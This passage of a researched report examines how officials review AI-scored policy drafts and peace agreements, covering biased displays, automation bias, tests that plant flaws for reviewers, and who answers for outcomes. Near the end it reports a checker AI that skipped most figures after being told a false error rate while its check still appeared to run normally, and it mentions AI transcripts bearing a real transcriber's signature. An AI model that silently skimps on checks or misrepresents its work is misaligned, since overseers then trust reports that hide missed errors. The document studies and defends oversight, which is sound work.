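Half of Y's cells are amber if green starts at 7, but all of them are green if it starts at 6, even though no party has changed its mind. The last two rows use a rule from bargaining theory that multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. If having no deal is worth 1 to each party, X's gains are 8, 8, 8 and 2. Raising that value to 2 halves D's gain from X and reverses the result.

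A radar chart favors X even more than the average does. With four evenly spaced spokes, the area of the shape is half the product of its two diagonals. X covers ½ × 18 × 12 = 108 units and Y covers ½ × 12 × 14 = 84. X's average is 15% higher than Y's, but its area is 29% larger.

Suppose the scores could be wrong by one point, which is a modest error for a guess about a government's private intentions. Green starts at 7, so Y would be all green if its two 6s should be 7s, and all amber if its two 7s should be 6s. If red covers everything below 5, a one-point error changes none of X's colours. X's ratings therefore look more certain than Y's, even though the scores are equally uncertain.

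A one-point error in one score moves an average of four by only a quarter of a point, so X would keep its lead. But if all of X's scores are a point too high, the two agreements tie at 6.5. That could easily happen if the same experts or model scored the agreements for every party, with the same bias each time. Y's lead on the lowest score is safer here, because Y would still be ahead by 5 to 4 even if every score were wrong by a point in the direction that hurts it.

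A minimum line can also hide uncertainty about whether a proposal is acceptable to every party. If every party's minimum is 6, Y passes, but A and C score exactly 6. If each score has an independent 20% chance of being one point too high, there is a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance that at least one of A and C is actually below its minimum, but the chart would show all four parties at or above the line.

Which rule to use depends largely on who D is. If D has to sign, and a score of 3 means that it won't, X is not a possible agreement, whatever its average. If D is an outside state whose approval would help but isn't required, X may well be the better choice. Averaging also assumes that a 9 for one party is worth as much as a 9 for another, which is a political judgement.

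### How display affects choice

None of the experiments described here tested negotiators or ministers choosing between agreements. The nearest evidence comes from *Preferences for Peace between Ukraine and Russia*, in which 53 people attending the 2025 Munich Security Conference chose between possible settlements that differed in their terms but not in how they were presented. The other studies involve tasks such as rating products and staffing hospital wards, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in a negotiation.

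People tend to favour whatever comes first in a list. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) studied a platform for short-term work and found that users were about ten percentage points less likely to save the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. Some of that difference may be because the platform put better recommendations higher. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) presented options in random order, which avoids this problem, and still found a position bias in people that was stronger than in most of the AI agents it tested.

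The timing of a score matters as well. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary had more effect on people's ratings when they saw it before user reviews than when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had the same influence in either position. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) measured anchoring, the pull of a number that people have just seen, as

|estimate − number shown| / |true value − number shown|

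A result of 0 means that someone copied the number, and 1 means that they gave the right answer. Showing the number after the background information reduces its influence but does not eliminate it. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came after. If a chart shows 9 and the right answer is 5, those averages correspond to estimates of about 7.0 and 6.3.

Expertise offers limited protection against being swayed by an AI score. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one assessment alone and a second with an AI score shown. In the second, they gave the score almost as much weight as their own first judgement, and moved towards it whether this made them more or less accurate. The effect appeared to be stronger under time pressure, which is normal in peace talks.

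The Winton Centre in Cambridge studied risk matrices, grids that colour each risk by its likelihood and impact, and found that people were biased towards moving risks from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. With a colour-coded chart of each party's score under a peace agreement, negotiators might use a concession to raise one party from 6 to 7, where its cell turns green, when another party needs help to get from 3 to 4 but would stay red. The Centre advises against using colour in risk matrices when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

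The particular colours probably matter less than the boundaries between them, so replacing red and green with blue and orange would not solve the main problem. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* reviewed 50 results from research that includes the well-known claim that seeing red before a test harms performance. Of these, 28 showed no effect and seven were mixed.

Colour does work well for one task, finding charts with values outside a set range. In *The Now and Then* (2026), it worked better for this than shaded bands. A peace chart could use a single colour to flag any party below its minimum and leave the rest uncoloured.

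Showing uncertainty tends to make people less confident, but this is not necessarily a drawback. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) felt less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence did not reliably indicate how well they decided. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people advised by an AI on moves in a board game accepted wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often when the advice was hedged. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), so it needs to be replicated.

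*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that people can read a chart of probabilities correctly and still make a poor decision. The display should therefore state the consequence as well as the range, for example "A may be below its minimum". Some evidence also suggests that adding a statement of forecasters' confidence to a range makes people more risk-averse, and *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) set out to test this further. In a war, it is unclear whether that favours signing or refusing, since both can be dangerous.

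Charts should also mark a score as "unknown" where the experts have no good basis for one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people were much less willing to withhold an answer when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong, and their stated confidence nearly doubled. A heatmap with a score in every cell could plausibly have the same effects on a minister.

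### Showing reasons that people have checked

A score of 3 for D gives no clue to what D objects to. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, build their scores from reasons, so a reader can trace a result back to its source. They look for a zone of possible agreement, meaning the set of deals that both sides could accept, between Israelis and Palestinians. The method has five steps:

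1. List the possible clauses. Cavatorta and Rago use eight, including a freeze on settlement building and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people.
2. Record which clauses each side wants. A clause that a side wants counts for every agreement that includes it and against every agreement that leaves it out. An unwanted clause does the opposite.
3. Attach reasons for and against each side's position on a clause, and give each reason a strength between 0 and 1.
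4. Calculate the strength of each position from its reasons.
5. Combine both sides' positions to score every agreement, and keep those that score above the neutral value of 0.5.

Let *E* be the total strength of the arguments for something minus the total strength of those against it. Starting from the neutral value, the scoring rule gives

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)

when *E* is positive, and subtracts the last term when *E* is negative. A position with one supporting reason of 0.69 and no opposing reason has a strength of 0.66. An opposing reason of 0.40 reduces that to 0.54.

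To see how this finds a compromise, suppose Israelis want recognition and oppose the freeze, while Palestinians want the freeze and oppose recognition. Each side backs its own demand with a strength of 0.66 but opposes the other's with a strength of only 0.54, because some of its own people see a case for conceding. An agreement with both clauses has an *E* of 2 × 0.66 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.24, so it scores about 0.53 and falls inside the zone. An agreement with neither clause scores lower, at 0.47, because each side cares more about what it would gain than about what it would give up.

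For their main illustration, Cavatorta and Rago had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 search published opinion polls for reasons, then checked each reason by hand against its source. The quotation had to appear word for word, the source's name and web address had to be right, and the passage had to contain a percentage and identify the population. Twenty-nine reasons from seven reports passed. Unrestricted access to holy sites, which both sides wanted, appeared in more of the acceptable agreements than any other change, and recognition of Israel appeared in the fewest.

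These checks can catch an invented quotation, but they can miss a genuine one that doesn't support the point. For example, a poll in which 69% of Palestinians were satisfied with a prisoner release became a reason of strength 0.69 for the clause on a mutual prisoner amnesty. Someone can welcome a release and still oppose an amnesty that also frees people on the other side. A reviewer should therefore check that each quotation is genuine and that it supports the clause.

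The method is not ready to act as a filter. Cavatorta and Rago tested its scoring on survey data from 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians, using their views on each clause but no separate reasons. Its ranking of 64 agreements had a correlation of 0.448 with the public's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. A majority preferred 56 of the 64 agreements to the status quo, and the method ranked 63 above it. The published accuracy figures imply that the majority preferred 55 of those 63, as well as the one agreement the method rejected. Accepting all 64 would therefore have been slightly more accurate. Cavatorta and Rago acknowledge that the target was easy and call the experiments preliminary. They also assume that people give their opinions truthfully, but negotiators often have reason not to.

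The method can still improve a display. A minister who sees a low score could look up the poll behind it, challenge it, or ask whether a different clause would meet the same concern.

### A better page for the decision-maker

A better display begins with the terms of each agreement and the main reasons for and against them, without scores. It rotates the order of the agreements so that the same one doesn't always come first. The decision-maker writes down which agreement looks best and which party is most likely to refuse it before seeing the scores. The scores then appear as ranges, with their date and source. A table below them, like the one for X and Y, shows which agreement wins under each rule.

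The evidence for withholding scores is good but mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which making people commit to a judgement first, or withholding information from them, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, and the pathology experts also moved towards the AI score after judging alone. Decision-makers who judge first can still be swayed by the scores, but recording their first judgement makes it possible to see how far the scores changed their mind, as on the reviewer's form proposed for HUD.

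Reasons have to be quick to check. In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A short quotation with a link to its source meets this condition, unlike an assertion such as "Europe would object on principle."

The ranges should also show which sources disagree. For its October 2025 survey, CSIS used GPT-4o-mini to stand in for national leaders, asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. Averaging removes most of the variation between answers but not a bias that all 1,000 share, so a narrow range around the average would be misleading. It is more informative to compare the survey's results with the experts' views and with the model-based survey in the November article.

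| Clause | Experts | Language models | What a single colour would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of frozen Russian assets | A possible bargaining chip | Off limits | The two sources disagree about whether to offer it |
| Limits on Ukraine's forces | Ukrainian satisfaction near zero | Likely to sow renewed violence | The limit could be 600,000 troops or far fewer |
| Western access to Ukrainian resources | Promising | Close to a red line for Moscow in October, very positive overall in November | One party may object to a clause that looks good overall |
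| NATO membership for Ukraine | Off the table for now | Off the table in October, more open to bargaining than experts thought in November | The models' answer changed within five weeks |

### The objection that busy people need a summary

A minister may have ten minutes for a decision and several others to make that day. If the page is too long, the minister won't read it and will rely on an aide's spoken summary, which nobody can check. People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

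The objection is right that decision-makers need a summary, but the summary doesn't have to be a heatmap. In online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, found that risk matrices were not always better than plain text. For X and Y, a few sentences would do:

"X gives A, B and C more than Y does, but D would probably refuse it. Y keeps all four parties at 6 or above, though A and C may be close to their minimum. X is worth choosing only if the deal can work without D."

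That takes about 15 seconds to read. Unlike an average, it states the fact the choice depends on and leaves the decision to the minister. Putting it before the chart takes no extra time, and the experiments on anchoring suggest the order matters. The first judgement can be the answer to a single question, such as "Which party is most likely to walk out, and over what?" An adviser can study the full page and bring it to the meeting in case the minister wants to see why D scored 3.

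Even this may be unnecessary for a routine and easily reversible choice, where it is probably enough to flag any party that falls below its minimum, but a peace agreement justifies the extra few minutes.

Mediators could test these displays on themselves. Drawing on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds recommend in *AI and the Future of Mediation* developing AI evaluations specifically for mediation and starting with a narrow pilot of a simulation tool. Such a pilot could randomly assign mediators to see either the scores or the terms first. If each person judged one agreement, the pilot would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in *Bias by Necessity*. A workshop of 45 would be too small for that design but might be enough if each mediator judged several agreements in both formats.

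## Testing whether reviewers catch bad candidates

Reviewers can still pass a bad draft when they have enough time, an unbiased review form and a chart that isn't misleading. An agency can find out whether its reviewers catch bad drafts only by testing them, and governments rarely do. Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). None required an agency to test beforehand whether its staff could oversee the algorithms.

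### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found three kinds of requirement for human oversight. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions by a machine alone, and an agency can meet this requirement by having someone click "approve". Others leave the final decision to a person. The most demanding documents require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the software, can override it and weighs all the relevant information.

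He argues that the evidence supports none of the three. People tend to discount accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often depart from risk scores, but mostly to detain people the software recommended releasing. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

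Green also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes how an organisation installs a system because it does a job better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check that it does the job well. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. Similarly, agencies that use automated search can't claim both that the software found options nobody had considered and that it had no influence on the choice.

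Green would make agencies justify each tool in a written report. The report would include experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, showing that people can oversee the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the tool.

Some of the evidence he cites counts against his view. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) evaluated a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that staff overrode many of the software's errors. This makes it hard to maintain that people can never catch such errors. The weaker claim, that nobody should assume they can, is well supported and is enough to justify testing.

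### Conditions for oversight to work

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reached a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists assumptions that often prove false, such as that software will hand over unusual cases, that staff know when to step in, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. It then adopts four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a wish to reduce the risk.

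The last two depend more on the institution than on the software. In Poland, job-centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets were based on the number of notices, and many employees sent them without reviewing them properly.

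A European Commission study described by the EDPS suggests that loyalty has a similar effect. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers who work for the office that wants a new rule may therefore notice a flaw and let it through. A test should include some flaws that would embarrass the institution if a reviewer reported them.

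### What the experiments found

In one experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

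People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 9.0% is 143 out of 1,592, which seems to include trials where the advice was correct, so the public probably followed more than 9.0% of the wrong advice. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, so a test that counts only missed flaws would make suspicious reviewers look better than they are.

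Officials may also follow advice selectively. Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) cites work on public officials by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. A reviewer of peace terms might accept a low score for a government he already considers unreasonable, and question the same score for an ally. An agency can test for this by giving reviewers the same flawed clause with the parties' names swapped.

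The social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his own research relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. They were then less able to detect even obvious errors when those systems made them. An agency should therefore test its reviewers again after several months, since a good result in the first week may not last.

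### Which findings apply to draft policies

The percentages from these experiments don't apply to reviews of draft regulations. Most of the experiments asked for a quick decision on one case, usually with a right answer. A draft regulation can have several defects and no agreed ideal version, and several offices may study it for weeks.

The causes of the errors probably apply to rulemaking too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that people rely on software more when the task is complex or time is short, and both are normal in rulemaking. Green describes experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk than to other considerations. A tool that flags every cost to business could likewise distract a reviewer from the people a rule protects.

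The finding that overrides usually do harm is less likely to apply to legal drafting. It comes from statistical prediction, where software is often more accurate than people, and that is not evidence that software writes better law than officials. An official may also know things that are absent from the draft, and checking a citation takes much less time than writing the clause. Bainbridge's argument is stronger for simulations, because no official can work out the level of Lake Mead in 2040 by reading the plan.

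When a reviewer misses a wrong risk score, it affects one defendant, but a missed flaw in a regulation affects everyone the regulation covers. A miss rate that is acceptable in a hospital or court may therefore be too high for reviewing proposed policies and agreements.

### Negotiators who trust themselves to notice

The closest study to reviewing draft agreements is *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, by Ma, Mei and colleagues (2025). They interviewed 14 humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with governments and armed groups for access to people in need. They then watched another 18 prepare for negotiations using anonymised real cases, first with ChatGPT and then with a tool that set out facts, red lines and possible compromises for the user to edit.

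The negotiators tolerated some errors and bias. "Even if AI is not right, we can tell," said one, who found that the team could still use a wrong answer to challenge its own ideas. They checked doubtful points with colleagues and people on the ground. One said he sorted the output into what he already knew, what was definitely wrong or incomplete, and what he had to verify. Several worried more about novices, who might not recognise a mistake. Participants noted that the software did not ask about missing information as a human colleague would.

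These habits are sensible, but Ma and colleagues studied the negotiators' opinions and working methods, not how many errors they caught. Experience did not protect the radiologists. Asking a colleague also helps less if the colleague has read the same AI summary, because this risks the convergence that Helming and Marsh describe.

Checking a document against outside sources is a stronger test than rereading it. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, the public-sector practitioner Karl Hopkins describes a court case, *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents. A more careful reading of the transcripts would not have revealed either problem.

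### How to plant flaws

Airports already test their screeners while they work. Software known as Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners at once whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS recommends it as a way to keep people alert when real problems are rare. An agency could adapt the method to draft policies:

1. Someone outside the review team takes real candidates and puts one serious flaw in each. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers useful models from research papers: a number that contradicts a table, a reversed conclusion, and a description that doesn't match its chart. For policies, the tester can add a misread statute, two incompatible clauses or a missing party.
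2. A specialist confirms that each flaw is real and that reviewers could find it with the documents they have.
3. The tester runs the flawed drafts through the scorer and keeps mainly those that score well. If the flawed drafts all scored badly, reviewers could catch them by following the software.
4. The tester mixes them into the normal work at random. Reviewers know that the agency plants flaws, but not when or how many.
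5. The tester records whether each reviewer found the actual flaw and whether the correction survived. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented cases from an AI-written draft, but the uncorrected version still reached the court.
6. The tester removes every planted draft before the shortlist goes to the decision-maker, and shows reviewers what they missed.

Suppose a batch of 400 drafts includes 20 with planted flaws, and reviewers catch 12 of them. Their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%, so this test can't show whether they miss most flaws or catch four in five. With 100 planted flaws and 60 catches, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. An agency can reach 100 planted flaws over several batches, provided the software, the reviewers and the time per draft stay much the same.

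The agency can also use this result to estimate how many real flaws reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers flag 30 of the 380 genuine drafts, and a specialist confirms that 18 are flawed. If reviewers find real flaws as often as planted ones, the genuine drafts contained about 18 / 0.6 = 30 flawed ones, and 12 got through. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of about 4 to 32 missed drafts. Reviewers also flagged 12 sound drafts, a false alarm rate of about 3%. The agency needs both rates because a reviewer could achieve a perfect detection rate by rejecting every draft.

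The agency should set a pass mark before the test. If it wants the whole confidence interval to be above 80%, reviewers must catch all 20 planted flaws, because catching 19 gives a lower limit of about 75%. That may be too strict for a minor rule, but doing the calculation keeps anyone from treating a small test as proof that reviewers are reliable.

Reviewers may see planted flaws as a trap, especially if managers use the results to rank them. The agency should publish results for the review gate as a whole. If the score is low, it should first examine whether reviewers have enough time, training and documents. Reviewers who know about the test may also be more careful than usual. This helps if planting continues, but a single announced test will probably overstate how well they normally perform.

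Testers can plant a false citation in a candidate to see whether reviewers catch it, but they can't plant an unfair compromise if people disagree about what is fair. Green argues that effective oversight would make an unjust tool harder to oppose, because the agency using it could point to its quality control. A good detection rate is therefore evidence that reviewers notice mistakes, but not that the search had the right goals.

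### Why the override rate proves little

Many institutions track the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers reject the software's recommendation. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred too much, or the tool may usually have been right.

The table shows three invented offices. In each, the software recommends approving all 400 drafts and reviewers override it 12 times.

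| Office | Flawed drafts | Flawed drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Override rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| B | 60 | 12 | 0 | 3% | 20% |
| C | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3% | 0% |

Offices A, B and C have the same override rate, but A has excellent reviewers, B lets 48 flawed drafts through, and C would do better without any review.

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one, as the judges' decisions show. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. An agency that responded by setting a quota for overrides would encourage its staff to reject sound drafts. The rate is more useful for showing when something should be investigated, such as when it halves after a software update or when one reviewer's rate is a tenth of a colleague's.

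### Reading time, hidden scores and second reviewers

Reading time is a better warning sign, although still crude. A reviewer who approves a 2,400-word draft after two minutes has not read it, since reading it takes about ten minutes. A long time is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the draft, because they may have been doing something else.

A simple formula shows what extra time might achieve. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a flaw within *V* minutes is

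s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw. If κ is 20 minutes, a reviewer catches about 60% of flaws in 18 minutes but needs 46 minutes to catch 90%. Lijo, an independent researcher, presents this as a model and not as a finding about people. It also assumes that enough reading will eventually reveal any flaw, which is untrue if the reviewer lacks the relevant statute. An agency can check the model by giving reviewers different amounts of time for drafts with planted flaws.

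An agency can test whether the score itself misleads reviewers by hiding it from some of them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a suitable design from ICML, a machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. An agency could send each planted draft to one reviewer who sees its score and another who doesn't. If reviewers catch 70% of planted drafts without the score and 45% with it, the agency would need about 60 planted drafts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and probably fewer if both groups read the same drafts.

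Two reviewers can also reveal how much both have missed. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence, where the second confirms or challenges the first, from those who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. A test needs the parallel arrangement, as on the form proposed for HUD. If one reviewer finds *a* flawed drafts, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

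N = a × b / m

If one reviewer lists 30 flaws, the other lists 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so about four remain. But both reviewers will tend to find the flaws that are easier to spot, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Planted flaws help because the tester knows how many there are.

Simple agreement between reviewers is much less informative. Two people who each approve 95% of drafts at random will agree on about 90% of them.

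### When there are too few reviewers

Testing reviewers takes staff, and some agencies have been losing them. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was speaking about IT, where limiting an agent's access can contain some of the damage, but it does not correct a regulation that misreads the law.

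HUD, where SweetREX needed lawyers to check its drafts, has a similar shortage. National Mortgage News' *HUD memo reportedly warns of staff cut impact on mortgages* relays a Bloomberg CityLab report that 39% of staff had left the department's Office of General Counsel since 21 January 2025. The office reportedly wrote the memo, so it had a reason to stress the harm, and HUD declined to confirm the memo.

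If the number of drafts stays the same, losing 39% of the lawyers cuts the average time per draft from, say, 30 minutes to about 18. With κ at 20 minutes, detection falls from 78% to 60%, so the share of flaws that get through rises from 22% to 40%, even though a lawyer still approves every draft.

An agency in this position has four main options.

| Response | Benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
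| Fewer candidates | More time for each draft | The filter has more influence over the result |
| Review by risk | Lawyers concentrate on the most harmful errors | A draft with the wrong risk rating gets little scrutiny |
| Machine pre-checks | Reviewers spend less time on broken citations and sums | Reviewers relax, or the checker misses the same things as the generator |
| Not using the tool | Staff no longer have to check its output | The agency may miss good options that a search would find |

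The simplest way to give reviewers enough time is to cut the number of candidates. With 39% fewer lawyers, reducing a batch from 400 drafts to 244 restores the full 30 minutes per draft. The filter that removes the other drafts then needs closer checking, including a sample of its discards. Grouping the work may also help. In one project in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an AI agent trained 190 versions of a model over 16 rounds, and an astronomer working with it inspected the evidence between rounds. The paper credits the agent's freedom to work between inspections with reducing approval fatigue. This is the project's account of its own tool, but 16 careful reviews are plausibly better than 190 hurried ones.

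Matching the depth of review to risk makes sense if someone other than the software sets the risk level. A rule that removes a legal protection, affects many people or would be hard to reverse should get a full reading. Staff can read a random sample of the rest, with some deliberately flawed rules added to test whether reviewers still catch flaws in low-risk rules.

Adding a machine pre-check can make review worse, even though a language model can compare every citation with its source and isn't subject to fatigue. Suppose reviewers alone catch 60% of flaws. If a pre-check that catches 30% makes them less careful, so that they catch only 40%, the two together catch 58%. The agency should therefore test reviewers and the pre-check together as well as separately.

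Tests should also cover the instructions given to the checker. Lijo had one AI check short briefs that another had drafted, which contained figures from company filings. When he told the checker that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it actually did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true error rate. A reassuring sentence in a prompt can therefore make a checker skip most of the figures while the check still appears to run normally.

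Some officials may hope that a good enough generator will eventually make review unnecessary. Lijo calculates the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile as

q = κ / (c − R)

where *c* is the cost of a missed flaw in minutes and *R* is the cost of repairing it during review. In his example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q* is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, someone must check 352 drafts and find no flaws.

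A bad regulation takes far more staff time to undo. If it takes 1,000 hours and κ is 20 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.03%, and the agency would need roughly 9,000 flawless drafts in a row. It would have to restart the count after any major change to the software. Few agencies write that many rules, so most can't gather enough evidence to justify ending review of serious ones.

The remaining option is not to use the tool. Green would rely on people alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy. If the software is trustworthy but the decision needs discretion, he would have people decide by default and add the software only if rigorous research shows a benefit. Most contested rules and agreements need a lot of discretion, so the agency should have to produce that evidence.

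Officials working without software also make mistakes, and overworked staff make more of them. The comparison should therefore include planted flaws in drafts that people wrote, and it should count the time spent on review. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, Lijo calculates that review time alone limits GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speedup when an expert checks every output, and a faster generator would not raise that limit. If an agency can't assign enough reviewers to reach its own pass mark, it should use the tool on fewer rules or stop using it until the agency can.

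## Naming who answers for the chosen candidate

When a bad rule gets past even a well-tested reviewer, someone should have to explain how it happened. Automated search makes it easy for everyone involved to avoid answering for the result, though each may be telling the truth. The supplier can say that the software only makes suggestions, the modeller that the minister approved the goals, the panel that it followed the scores, and the minister that the experts recommended the plan.

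An institution can prevent this by dividing responsibility before the search runs and giving each part to a named person with the power to change it.

### Four responsibilities

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | What that person must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | The official who approved its use | Which tests it passed, how often it errs and which tasks it is unfit for |
| The criteria | The decision-maker, or a deputy named in writing | Why these goals count, and which come from a statute and which from political priorities |
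| The shortlist | The head of the panel or office that made the main cut | How many candidates the cut removed, under which rule, and what the best of them offered |
| The adoption | The person with legal authority to adopt the rule or sign the agreement | Why this candidate is better than the alternatives, including doing nothing |

The decision-maker will often be responsible for both setting the criteria and adopting a plan, but it helps to keep these responsibilities distinct because they fail in different ways. Suppose a river plan ruins a fishery. If nobody included fish among the goals, the criteria were at fault, and the minister could have read the final plan carefully without noticing the problem. If the filter dropped every plan that spared the fishery, the head of the panel has to explain why. If the river model got the water temperature wrong, whoever approved the model has to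 answer for the error. The minister answers for the adoption if they passed over a better plan on the shortlist.

An agency can't leave responsibility for the tool with the supplier. According to an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, prompted partly by SweetREX, rulemaking depends on transparency, but government purchasing favours quick commercial deals that often lack a thorough transparency audit. The official who approves a tool should therefore get answers about its testing before signing the contract, while the supplier still has a reason to give them.

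The person who promotes a tool should not also certify its drafts. The US Transportation Department's plan to write rules with Gemini, Google's language model, shows how easily one office can end up doing both.

### Twenty minutes to a draft rule

In December 2025, more than 100 of the department's employees attended a demonstration of Gemini. ProPublica reported on the plan the following month, using internal records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. According to notes of a later meeting, the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. A rule could then go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We're flooding the zone," he said, and he wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect or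 even very good.

At the demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part of a rule that binds people. Most of the rest of a notice is the preamble, where the agency explains its reasoning, and the presenter reportedly dismissed much of the preamble as "word salad". So 80% to 90% could be a fair estimate of the share of pages Gemini can write, but it is a poor guide to how much of the decision Gemini can make.

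Staff told ProPublica that the work requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Another expected to spend their time proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The presenter seemed unworried about invented facts because staff would catch them, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since the president returned to office.

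The department did not answer ProPublica's questions, so its case has to come from its own messages and documents. Daniel Cohen, a department lawyer, invited colleagues to see tools that would help them "do our job better and faster". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes AI as a critical enabler of its safety mission. There is a reasonable argument behind this, since complex rules can take years to write and people can be hurt while an outdated safety rule remains in force. Some of the researchers ProPublica consulted thought Gemini could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. FedScoop's *Pipeline safety agency's proposed pilot for ChatGPT in rulemaking raises questions* describes an earlier proposal of this kind at one of the department's own agencies.

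### What the department has done since

In April 2026 the department adopted a rule about how it makes rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) does not set up a special route for AI drafts, but it gives almost every step an owner:

1. The head of an agency within the department, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requests permission to start, stating the need for the rule, its legal authority and its economic effect.
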